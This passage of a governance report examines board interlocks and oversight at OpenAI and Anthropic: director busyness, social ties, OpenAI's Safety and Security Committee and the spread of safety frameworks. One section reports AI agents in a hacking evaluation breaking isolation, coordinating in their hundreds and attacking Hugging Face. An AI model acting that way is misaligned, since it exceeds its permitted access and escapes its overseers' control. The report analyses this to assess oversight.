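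This was the reverse of cooptation, because the funder wanted the seat to influence the organization. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups concerned about AI risk, including some of its own grantees.

The OpenAI grant was large by the standards of the field. Later that year, Open Philanthropy recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

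Open Philanthropy made the grant and gained the board seat at the same time, but personal ties to OpenAI predated both. Dario Amodei and Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was already engaged to Daniela Amodei. The grant page disclosed these ties. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger deal.

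OpenAI might have given Open Philanthropy the board seat without the grant. An account in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* describes Altman as making a friendly invitation rather than offering to sell a seat. If that is right, Open Philanthropy may have paid more than it needed to.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI gained a major safety funder's public alignment from Open Philanthropy's grant, rather than a meaningful amount of money. The grant signaled this alignment because, by Hoffman's count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. On this view, the deal also involved some ordinary cooptation, because Open Philanthropy would find it more awkward to criticize an organization it had endorsed so strongly.

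Open Philanthropy's reasoning partly supports Hoffman. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources. That revenue made OpenAI less dependent on the funder, but it also weakened any threat not to renew the grant. Most of the funder's formal leverage therefore had to come from its board seat.

#### What the funder gained

Open Philanthropy sensibly chose to judge the partnership by whether it led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. The effect on OpenAI is hard to judge. A commenter in the same online discussion wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging other leaders to think about them, but warned that it is difficult to establish what any one director changed. Such encouragement is a modest achievement unless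 it led to different decisions.

Agreement between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy would be poor evidence of influence, because much of it came before Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks. By the time of the grant, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and the funder no longer knew of any clear disagreements. Someone who compared the two only in 2018 might have credited Karnofsky with this earlier change.

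The personal ties make the value of the seat even harder to isolate. Two OpenAI researchers were Karnofsky's advisers and housemates, so he could have learned a lot about the organization without being a director. But they could not have given him a vote on its structure, and he was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The minutes of the board's discussions might show whether he won any safeguards or opposed any of the terms, which can't be determined from the public outcome alone.

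Karnofsky also kept his seat after the three-year grant was due to end in 2020. He left in 2021 because his wife's role in founding Anthropic created a conflict of interest. If his seat helped Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, join the board, that may have been its most important effect, because she later voted to dismiss Altman. But she did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board, so her vote is weak evidence of what it wanted.

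Open Philanthropy bought access and a board vote for about four years, and probably some extra attention to safety. The evidence doesn't show that it got $30 million worth of changes at OpenAI. The grant could still have been reasonable in 2017, since Open Philanthropy said it was willing to spend heavily for a small chance of a very large impact.

### Muehlhauser's seat at Anthropic

Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he worked for Open Philanthropy, which gave Anthropic no grant like the one it gave OpenAI. Open Philanthropy therefore had no comparable payments to withhold. Any influence Muehlhauser had as a director would have come from his vote, his arguments and his colleagues' respect for him.

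Muehlhauser resigned from Anthropic's board in 2024. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* said he had decided to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser more specifically described a conflict between the board seat and Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who has to choose between conflicting roles ends up focusing on one of them.

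The conflict is that Open Philanthropy paid for work on how governments should regulate AI, and Anthropic would have to follow those regulations. Opponents of a proposed law could portray its supporters as working for Anthropic, even if the company disliked the law.

A shared director could face a conflict even if the company is serious about safety and welcomes strong regulation, because two organizations can both want regulation and still disagree about its cost, its timing or which companies it should cover. Outsiders would have had trouble telling whether Muehlhauser's position on one of these questions came from his employer or from the company he helped govern.

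Anthropic announced his resignation together with the appointment of Kreps, whom the LTBT had chosen. This makes it hard to tell what difference his seat had made by comparing Anthropic's decisions before and after he left. Any later change in Anthropic's safety policy could come from losing a funder's employee or from gaining a director appointed by the trust.

Karnofsky faced a related conflict at the funder. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy's staff partly because people were confused about his role in its grants, and that his marriage added to the confusion. He intended to stay on its board. If he was still on the board when he joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, the funder and the lab would again have been tied under the looser definition of an interlock. But this time an employee of the lab would have had a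 vote at the funder, and the main concern would be grants to the lab's critics and evaluators. A rule requiring him to abstain only on grants to Anthropic would not have covered those.

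## Oversight when the overseer and the overseen share directors

An abstention rule can deal with a conflict over one grant. It doesn't help when one board exists to supervise another and most of the same people sit on both, because those directors would have to abstain from the supervision itself. OpenAI's two boards have been in that position since October 2025.

Sharing directors can weaken oversight through lack of time, personal ties or divided duties. A director with many seats may have too little time for any of them. One who is close to the chief executive may not want to dismiss them or even ask awkward questions. A director's duties to two organizations with different aims can also conflict. These problems need different remedies. A cap on seats would help an overworked director but wouldn't end a friendship, and duties could still conflict even if the director had plenty of time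 and no friends in management.

### Directors with too little time

In December 2000, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that George W. Bush would nominate Elaine Chao to his cabinet, and she later gave up her seats on six company boards. Around the day of the report, shares in all six companies rose, by an average of 3.8% more than the market's movements would predict. Fich and Shivdasani (2006) open *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* with this case, though they admit that investors may have been pleased about Chao's new political influence.

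Fich and Shivdasani's main study covers 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They counted an outside director as busy if they sat on at least three company boards, and a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors were busy. About a fifth of the boards were busy. Companies with busy boards had a return on assets (operating profit as a share of assets) about 0.24 percentage points lower, a difference Fich and Shivdasani accept is not large.

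When a company's return on assets fell by 50% relative to its industry, an ordinary board became 3.52 percentage points more likely to force out the chief executive, while a busy board became only 0.59 points more likely to do so. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the data included just 58 forced departures, and only about 12 of those would be from companies with busy boards if such boards had a proportional share.

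The results also depend on the measure of busyness. When Fich and Shivdasani used the average number of seats per director, they found no significant relationship with a company's market value. In 1993 the outside directors of Host Marriott averaged 3.5 seats, and those of the newspaper company Gannett averaged 3.4. Host Marriott's board counted as busy because two of its four outside directors had at least three seats. Gannett's did not, because only two of its five did, although one of those two sat on nine boards. A threshold makes sense for decisions that need a majority, such as dismissing a chief executive, but it could miss the harm done by one overloaded committee chair.

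Fich and Shivdasani also found that companies were more likely to appoint a busy director if the other companies where that person served were doing well. This fits the view that holding many seats is a sign of ability. If it is, their comparison may understate the harm from overwork.

*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) got around this problem by studying directors whose workload rose unexpectedly. Suppose two directors sit on company A's audit committee and one dies. The survivor has to take over some of the committee's work, which leaves less time for company B, where the survivor is also a director. The paper compared companies like B with companies that also shared a director with A, but one who had not served on a committee with the director who died.

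One study examined 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007. Each death left extra work for the director's committee colleagues, some of whom also sat on the boards of other companies. After sudden deaths, shares in those other companies lost 1.55% on average, while shares in the comparison group barely moved, a difference of 1.74 percentage points. The affected companies later reported lower-quality earnings and paid their chief executives more, which suggests that their boards were monitoring less closely. Committee colleagues may also have been closer friends of the person who died, so grief could explain part of the result. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because 1.7% of a company's market value seems a lot for some extra committee work at another company.

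Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, used mergers to study what happens when directors lose a board seat. For each seat lost, return on assets rose by about 0.3% at the companies where the director remained, or nearly $6 million in operating income for the median company. The directors also became more likely to join and chair committees at those companies. The gains were largest when the board eliminated by the merger had met far away, as one would expect if travel and workload had been the problem.

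In *Busy directors and firm performance*, Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021) confirmed Hauser's result in an extended sample. They found bigger gains when the company that disappeared was in a different industry, which makes a change in competition an unlikely explanation.

A director who loses a seat can also lose useful contacts. In *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?*, Anna Bergman Brown, Jing Dai and Emanuel Zur used the same kind of merger and again found that performance improved on average, but it stayed the same or got worse if the abolished board had been especially well connected. The contacts mattered for advice on strategy and investment but had no significant effect on how well boards monitored financial reporting, which depended mostly on directors' time.

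This distinction matters for AI safety because a safety committee's main job is monitoring. A well-connected director may be worth having on a lab's main board even if overcommitted, but would be a poor choice for a committee that has to read test results before a model's release. *How valuable are independent directors* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) also found that distraction did more damage when it affected directors with key monitoring roles. It estimated that about a fifth of independent directors are seriously distracted in a typical year, and that these directors attend fewer meetings.

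Counting board seats is a poor way to measure how busy OpenAI's directors are. Fich and Shivdasani counted only the boards of publicly traded companies, so their count would exclude both of OpenAI's boards and the hospital and arts center where Robin Vince is also a director. A person with two OpenAI seats also doesn't have twice the work, since much of the material is the same. The directors' main jobs are probably a bigger constraint, since Vince, David Vélez, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo all run other companies. Brown, Dai and Zur found that when a director lost a seat on another board, companies gained less if that director was a chief executive or finance chief elsewhere, possibly because executives put the extra time into their main jobs.

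### Directors with ties to management

Stock exchanges and investors usually call directors independent if they have no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties to the test. In their data, 87% of boards were independent by the usual standard, but only 62% were by the stricter one.

The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied the pay more closely to results, and were quicker to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly. Friendship may not have caused the other boards' leniency, because a powerful chief executive might be able to get both friends on the board and a large salary. In that case, replacing the friends with strangers would change less than the comparison suggests.

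Two chief executives can also sit on each other's boards, which gives each a say in the other's pay. Hallock (1997), in *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation*, found that about 8% of chief executives in his sample of America's largest companies had this arrangement. They earned considerably more than the others, but they also tended to run larger companies, and most of the gap disappeared once he controlled for differences between companies and executives. When Hallock stopped counting pairs of companies with a documented business relationship as interlocked, the gap was as high as 17%. Such a relationship gives two companies an ordinary reason to exchange directors, so favors are a more plausible explanation for the remaining cases.

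Less visible ties may do more harm than obvious ones. *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover* (Balsam, Kwack and Lee, 2017) found that chief executives earned more when they and a supposedly independent director had a friend in common. It found no such link when the director was the chief executive's own friend, perhaps because directors with obvious ties worry about causing outrage. Chief executives with either kind of tie were forced out less often. A register of shared directors would miss most of these friendships, and many people in AI safety have friends in common.

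At OpenAI, the more visible problem is directors' business ties. Fich and Shivdasani classed directors with commercial ties to the company as "gray" rather than as outsiders. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from the autumn of 2026, reports that Taylor's company Sierra is an OpenAI partner and that D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

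Five of the nine directors on OpenAI's company board are outsiders if Taylor, Vélez and Vince count as gray and Sam Altman as an insider. If D'Angelo's Cerebras shares also count as a commercial tie, only four are outsiders. OpenAI has promised California that most of the company's directors will be independent, but the company's board itself decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

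### Two duties at OpenAI

Large samples are less helpful for judging divided duties, because few companies have a charity above them whose purpose may require the company to earn less. OpenAI does, and its restructuring needed the consent of two state officials who supervise charities. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27 of that year contains most of the rules that are supposed to keep the charity's purpose ahead of the company's profits:

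- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the information that the company's directors get.

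- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

The mission-only rule is probably the most valuable. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation has to balance the public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under the rule, directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions, so someone who sits on both boards has the same duty on each.

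The directors' duties can still diverge over anything that isn't a safety or security issue, and OpenAI hasn't published how it draws the line. How fast to train the next model, for example, could fall on either side. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. The directors who have divided duties on non-safety questions may also be the ones who decide whether a question is about safety.

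The training is the weakest of these protections. It can remind directors which organization they are acting for, but it can't make conflicting duties compatible. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to supervise the company.

#### How many directors sit on only one board

At the restructuring, one of the Foundation's eight directors, Kolter, sat only on its board. By November 2026, Christiano had joined him, making it two of eleven.

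Whether this met California's terms depends on the word "current". The agreement calls for "at least one current" Foundation director, in addition to the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and Christiano was not yet a director when OpenAI signed it. Delaware's parallel agreement required only that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI clearly met that requirement. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which gives the company poor marks for governance, accepts that the appointment satisfied California's terms, though it criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum.

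The minimum complicates the Foundation's most important general power, which is to appoint and remove the company's directors. If removal takes a simple majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to join them, and each of those nine would be voting on a fellow company director or on themselves. Shared directors may well supervise the company's managers properly, but it is much harder to see how they could supervise the board they sit on.

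The Foundation's directors could also change the committee's authority. California must receive advance notice of any material change but doesn't have to approve it, though the state could sue OpenAI if a change broke the agreement. The committee can stop the company from releasing a model, but it gets its powers from a board on which nine of the eleven members are also directors of that company.

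According to the coalition's 2025 statement, other shareholders can also remove directors of the company, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation, with its 26% stake, opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. This would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible if investors and employees agreed that a director was costing them a great deal of money.

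#### The case for shared boards

OpenAI's wish to avoid fragmented governance is reasonable, because directors of the company hear about budgets, hiring and product plans long before a finished model reaches a safety review. A separate foundation board might learn only what managers chose to send it, and could end up reviewing plans too late to change them.

But the observer's seat already solves much of this problem, because Kolter and Christiano can follow the company board's work without owing the company a director's loyalty. If the aim is to inform the Foundation, all of its directors could have the same arrangement. The shared seats add votes on the company's ordinary business, where a director's two duties are most likely to conflict. This fits Brown, Dai and Zur's finding that board connections improved advice but made no significant difference to monitoring.

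Even if the boards were completely separate, the Foundation would still have an interest in the company's profits. The coalition put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition thinks this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed where caution might serve the public better. The mission-only rule forbids the committee's members to consider that money in a safety decision, but they will still know about it.

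#### Two delays and a break-in

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. The committee had also delayed other models many times by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

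This is better evidence than a press release because Kolter gave it in court. A committee that existed only for show would have little reason to delay anything. But the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. A two-day wait for a missing test would barely affect OpenAI, so the lack of pushback would be unsurprising. A two-month delay while a rival released its own model would be much more impressive. It would also help to know how many models the committee had reviewed.

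Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to work in isolation. Instead about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. By the account of Not For Private Gain, which draws heavily on OpenAI's own technical report, OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to stop it:

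- Staff noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not understand what it meant.
- On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.
- OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the break-in, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

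These events can be worrying even if we accept Kolter's testimony. The delays he described concerned models nearing release, but the break-in happened during testing. The committee's remit covers both development and deployment, so it includes decisions about how to contain an unreleased model. We don't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. If nobody did, its power to stop a release didn't help, because managers were making the dangerous decisions before a release came up for review. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its judgment is in question.

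Limited staffing might explain how a committee could miss such signs. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive in September 2026. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

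The coalition is a critic, and outsiders might not see staff who work confidentially for the committee. The California agreement also obliges the company to lend employees and other resources to the Foundation when the Foundation reasonably needs them, but those employees would be reporting on their own colleagues. A few permanent staff who answered only to the committee would probably improve oversight more than another director with a full-time job, because they could follow tests daily and tell the committee what to ask about.

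On this evidence, the committee has real influence over releases, but its role in everything before a release is unproven. Knowing when it learned of the May and June warnings would reveal more about its reach than further rules would. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, and its first annual report on its mission, which the agreement requires, would be a good place to publish those dates.

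### Anthropic's separate trust

Anthropic has separated its overseers from its directors more cleanly. No trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust sits on Anthropic's board or has a financial stake in the company. Trustees therefore don't have to choose between a duty to the trust and a director's duty to Anthropic, and they don't profit if a model is released sooner.

The trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board but, unlike OpenAI's committee, has no publicly known right to halt a model's release. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors, or replace some of them and hope the new ones would act. The directors they elect owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trust, and have to consider its shareholders as well as its public purpose.

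This makes the trust better suited to slow problems than to emergencies. It could change the board of a company that had gradually stopped taking safety seriously, but it could do little about a release planned for next week. OpenAI's committee can stop such a release, but changing who runs the company would require most of the board above it to act against fellow directors.

The trustees also have to be willing to use their power. By leaving Kreps's old seat empty for months, they gave up their majority on the board and with it the ability to outvote the other directors. Perhaps they were searching for the right person before the company went public.

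Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This clause is useful if the trustees prove incompetent or the arrangement has a serious flaw, but it also means that the trustees remain independent only as long as enough stockholders tolerate it. The trustees are most likely to need their power in a dispute over something very expensive, which is also when investors would have the strongest reason to take it away.

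### November 2023

Before its restructuring, OpenAI had a single board at the top that met many of the formal tests of independence. In November 2023, three of its six members, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The other three, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside and held no shares in it. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, even if investors lost money.

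On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave few details. Nobody seriously disputed their legal authority to do this.

The directors who fired Altman could not keep him out. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. Many employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if the company fell apart. Altman was back within five days. McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. He and Altman are the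 only members of that board with seats today, and D'Angelo sits on the Safety and Security Committee, according to Inside Philanthropy.

The outside directors acted against Altman, the chief executive, but lost because other people controlled what OpenAI needed to keep operating. The board could choose a new chief executive, but employees could leave rather than work for that person, and Microsoft supplied most of the computing power and much of the money. Lack of time, friendship with Altman and divided duties don't explain this outcome well. The outside directors' other jobs may have left them too little time to prepare, but they still acted.

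A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. If the firm was right, the employees may have corrected the directors' mistake. But they signed their letter within days, before anyone had investigated, and there is little reason to think they would have waited for the evidence if the directors had been right.

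The episode also weakens the argument that sharing a board keeps overseers informed. In 2024 Toner said that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Three OpenAI executives sat on the board at the time, so the outside directors were meeting regularly with people who knew about the product. A right to receive the company's documents, such as Kolter now has, might have kept the outside directors better informed.

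Halting a release disrupts a company much less than dismissing its chief executive. Employees keep their jobs and shares, and the product may go on sale a few weeks later, so the committee's two formal requests plausibly met no resistance. A long halt to OpenAI's most important model shortly before a stock market listing would be closer to the events of 2023. The committee would then need to explain its decision publicly and in detail, which the old board never did, and have enough support among OpenAI's researchers to avoid a threat by nearly all of them to leave. Directors elected by Anthropic's trust would need to do the same if they ever tried to dismiss Dario Amodei.

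## How practices spread from board to board

Before a committee can halt a release, someone has to decide what would make a model too dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies on this. No lab had published such a policy before September 2023, but twelve companies had by December 2025. Sociologists call the spread of a practice between organizations diffusion. They have spent decades studying whether shared directors cause it, mostly by looking at takeover defenses, acquisitions and executive pay.

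A director who has watched one board adopt a policy knows what it cost, what the lawyers objected to and what went wrong. They can also reassure colleagues on another board who like the idea but don't want to be first. A director who has seen a practice on two or three boards may come to see it as normal for a well-run company and describe it that way.

If boards adopt a practice because a director knows how it works, one experienced director should be enough. If they adopt it because other companies' use of it reassures them or makes it seem normal, each additional tie to a company that has it should make adoption more likely, whether or not the practice works.

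### Poison pills and golden parachutes

A poison pill is a defense against hostile takeovers. If anyone acquires more than a set fraction of the company without the board's approval, it lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a bidder buys 20 million of them for $1 billion. The pill lets every other shareholder buy one new share at $25 for each share they hold. If they all do, the company takes in $2 billion and has 180 million shares worth about $39 each. The bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11%, and its value falls to about $780 million, so most bidders would rather negotiate with the board.

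A board can adopt a poison pill at a single meeting, without a shareholder vote. Gerald Davis (1991) studied how pills spread through the Fortune 500 from 1984 to 1989. The best predictor of whether a company adopted one was its number of ties to companies that already had. According to Chu and Davis's summary of the results, one such tie raised the rate of adoption by about 60%, and three ties more than doubled it. The effect peaked at six ties, where the rate was about two and a half times the rate with none. If a company with no ties to adopters had a 4% chance of adopting a pill in a given quarter, a company with one tie would have a chance of about 6.4%, and one with six ties about 10%.

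The first tie to an adopter made the most difference, as we would expect if directors mainly bring knowledge. But further ties added to the effect, which knowledge alone doesn't explain well. Companies with many ties to adopters may also have been more likely to be takeover targets.

A golden parachute is a contract that promises an executive a large payment if a takeover costs them their job. Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) found that poison pills spread quickly through shared directors, whereas golden parachutes spread slowly through local ties between companies. A dense national network of directors can spread a practice faster than sparse local ties can, but that doesn't explain why the two practices spread through different kinds of ties.

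Legitimacy is probably part of the answer. Outside directors who adopted a pill could expect shareholders to accuse them of protecting managers, and a colleague who had faced that accusation on another board could tell them how it went. With parachutes, the question was how much executives deserve, and the obvious comparison was with other executives in the same city. Visibility also matters, because a shared director adds little when a company can copy a public, easily understood practice from a filing or a newspaper, while a secret practice can spread only through private contacts.

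Golden parachutes also changed as they spread. Fiss, Kennedy and Davis argue in *How Golden Parachutes Unfolded* (2012) that adopters modify a controversial practice, so some versions are more extensive than others. A simple count of adopters doesn't distinguish generous parachutes from token ones.

### Acquisitions

Interlocks seem to affect business decisions such as acquisitions, as well as the adoption of pills, which are legal documents that may never be used. *Interorganizational Imitation* (1993), Pamela Haunschild's study of acquisitions by 327 companies between 1981 and 1990, found that managers imitated the acquisition activity of companies on whose boards they sat.

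Managers can have better or worse reasons to imitate other companies. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996) examined the choice of investment bank in 539 acquisitions and found three patterns that occurred independently of one another: copying whatever is common, copying certain kinds of company, and copying what appears to have worked, which is the only one that depends on results.

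In *When Do Interlocks Matter*, Haunschild and Beckman later found that companies were influenced more by information from similar companies than from dissimilar ones. The most influential director for a lab would therefore be one who also sat on a rival lab's board, which antitrust law forbids. Vélez and Vince, who run banks, are less likely to change how OpenAI tests its models.

### Backdated stock options

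Shared directors can also spread a harmful practice. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company grants options in June, when its shares cost $30, but dates the grant to April, when they cost $20. Each option is immediately worth at least $10, although shareholders believe it will pay off only if the price rises.

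Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, found that a company was more likely to start backdating stock options if one of its directors sat on the board of a company that had already done so. The increase was about a third of the average probability. If an average company had a 9% chance of starting, the tie would add about 3 percentage points.

That effect is smaller than the one in the study of pills, but the secrecy makes it more convincing. Many boards could have heard about pills from lawyers or the press. Companies across many industries are much less likely to have independently invented the same undisclosed trick.

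Backdating may have spread by routes other than shared directors. Bizjak and colleagues found that shared auditors and locations also helped to explain which companies started backdating, and *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?* investigates the role of law firms. Companies were more likely to start when their directors were receiving options at the same time, so some directors may have known that it was wrong. Bizjak and colleagues found little evidence that more independent boards were less likely to backdate, which is discouraging for anyone relying on board independence to stop a bad practice from spreading.

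### Stronger designs

Selection could account for some of these results. Marcus (2021), in *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices*, describes a study with Pouyan Foroughi, Vinh Nguyen and Hassan Tehranian that used changes in state law to address this problem. Some US states passed universal demand laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies in those states then adopted more takeover defenses.

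The researchers looked at companies incorporated in other states that had shared directors with the affected companies since before the laws passed. These companies also adopted more defenses, even though the laws didn't apply to them. The researchers scored each company on an index that gives one point for each provision protecting managers. When the laws led a company's peers to gain one point, the company itself gained about a third of a point, mostly by adopting poison pills and classified boards, where only some of the directors face election each year.

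Shared directors had less influence on boards with more experience of takeovers, which makes sense if these directors mainly bring knowledge. But the laws also led companies in the affected states to appoint more directors from management-friendly companies, so influence and selection were operating at the same time.

Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, used directors' ages to estimate how sharing exactly one director affected eight kinds of decision in pairs of companies. Many large US companies require directors to retire at a set age, often 72, and the date a director reaches that age is unrelated to whether two companies want similar dividends. The shared director raised the probability that one company would follow the other by 0.27 percentage points for starting a dividend, 0.64 for issuing new shares, 1.01 for a large dividend increase and 1.07 for a stock split. The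 estimates for the other four decisions, which included share buybacks and ending a dividend, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These effects are small, but they don't contradict Marcus's much larger figure, because Shi measures the effect of one tie on rare events, while Marcus's index combines changes at all of a company's peers. The small effects are a reason to distrust anecdotes, including one of Shi's own. Bill Campbell sat on the boards of Apple and Intuit, a financial software company. Intuit paid its first dividend in 2011, and Apple resumed dividends a few quarters later after a gap of 17 years. But Apple had also accumulated an enormous amount of cash that investors wanted it to return, which seems a better explanation.

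Shi found that busy directors were less likely to carry decisions from one board to another, perhaps because they had little time to explain them. Marcus reports that busy boards were influenced more, which may be because they had little time to question new ideas.

#### Fewer ties and more public comparison

How far a practice spreads also depends on the number of ties. Chu and Davis simulated how companies would adopt poison pills on the 1982 corporate network and on the sparser 2010 network, keeping the effect of each tie the same. After 20 simulated quarters, 62% of companies had adopted a pill on the 1982 network and 50% on the 2010 network. When adoption was fastest on the 1982 network, two-thirds of the companies adopting had ties to at least three earlier adopters. On the 2010 network, such companies never made up a majority of adopters. The simulation isolates the effect of having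 fewer ties and doesn't measure how practices actually spread in 2010.

Companies now have a public way to copy each other. Nili's *Peer Group Governance* reports that 93% of companies in the S&P 1500 compare themselves with a chosen group of peers, typically about 14 to 17 of them. They began doing this mainly to justify executives' pay, but they also use it to defend other policies. In 2024, American Tower defended its rule on which shareholders could call a special meeting by pointing out that most of its 23 peers were at least as restrictive.

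Nili found that when the companies a firm had named as its peers changed their governance, the firm tended to follow. There was no similar pattern with companies of about the same size in the same industry that the firm hadn't named. But firms choose their own peers and may choose the ones they already want to follow, so this correlation doesn't prove influence.

Practices may also spread through shared investors. *Traveling Governance Effect of Shareholder Activism* found that companies with the same activist investor tended to follow each other in adopting clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from executives. A funder could similarly spread practices among the nonprofits it supports.

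### The spread of frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might have to improve its security before training continues and, before release, restrict what users can ask. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

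#### Anthropic's first policy

The idea came from ARC Evals, then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and now the independent evaluator METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers write down which abilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections they need, how they will test, when they will pause, and how others can hold them to these commitments. It credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

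Anthropic (2023) had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, on September 19. It named Christiano and ARC Evals as the source of the framework and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This adoption is the best candidate for a practice carried by someone with a seat at both organizations, if his role as ARC's founder counts as a seat.

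But Christiano's working relationship with Anthropic seems enough to explain the policy. ARC Evals was helping Anthropic design tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, and he knew Anthropic's founders from their time at OpenAI. Anthropic credited ARC with the idea when it announced the policy, and its chief executive did the same in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. Anthropic also said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expected its board, not the trustees, to make the consequential decisions. It would probably have published much the same policy if Christiano had declined to become a trustee.

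Governments also had some influence. Anthropic listed British, European and American policy proposals among its inspirations and, in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Toner and McCauley had just left its board, and none of the three remaining directors came from an AI safety organization. The idea of such a framework more likely reached OpenAI through staff ties than through its board. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, so people at OpenAI already knew the evaluators and their methods.

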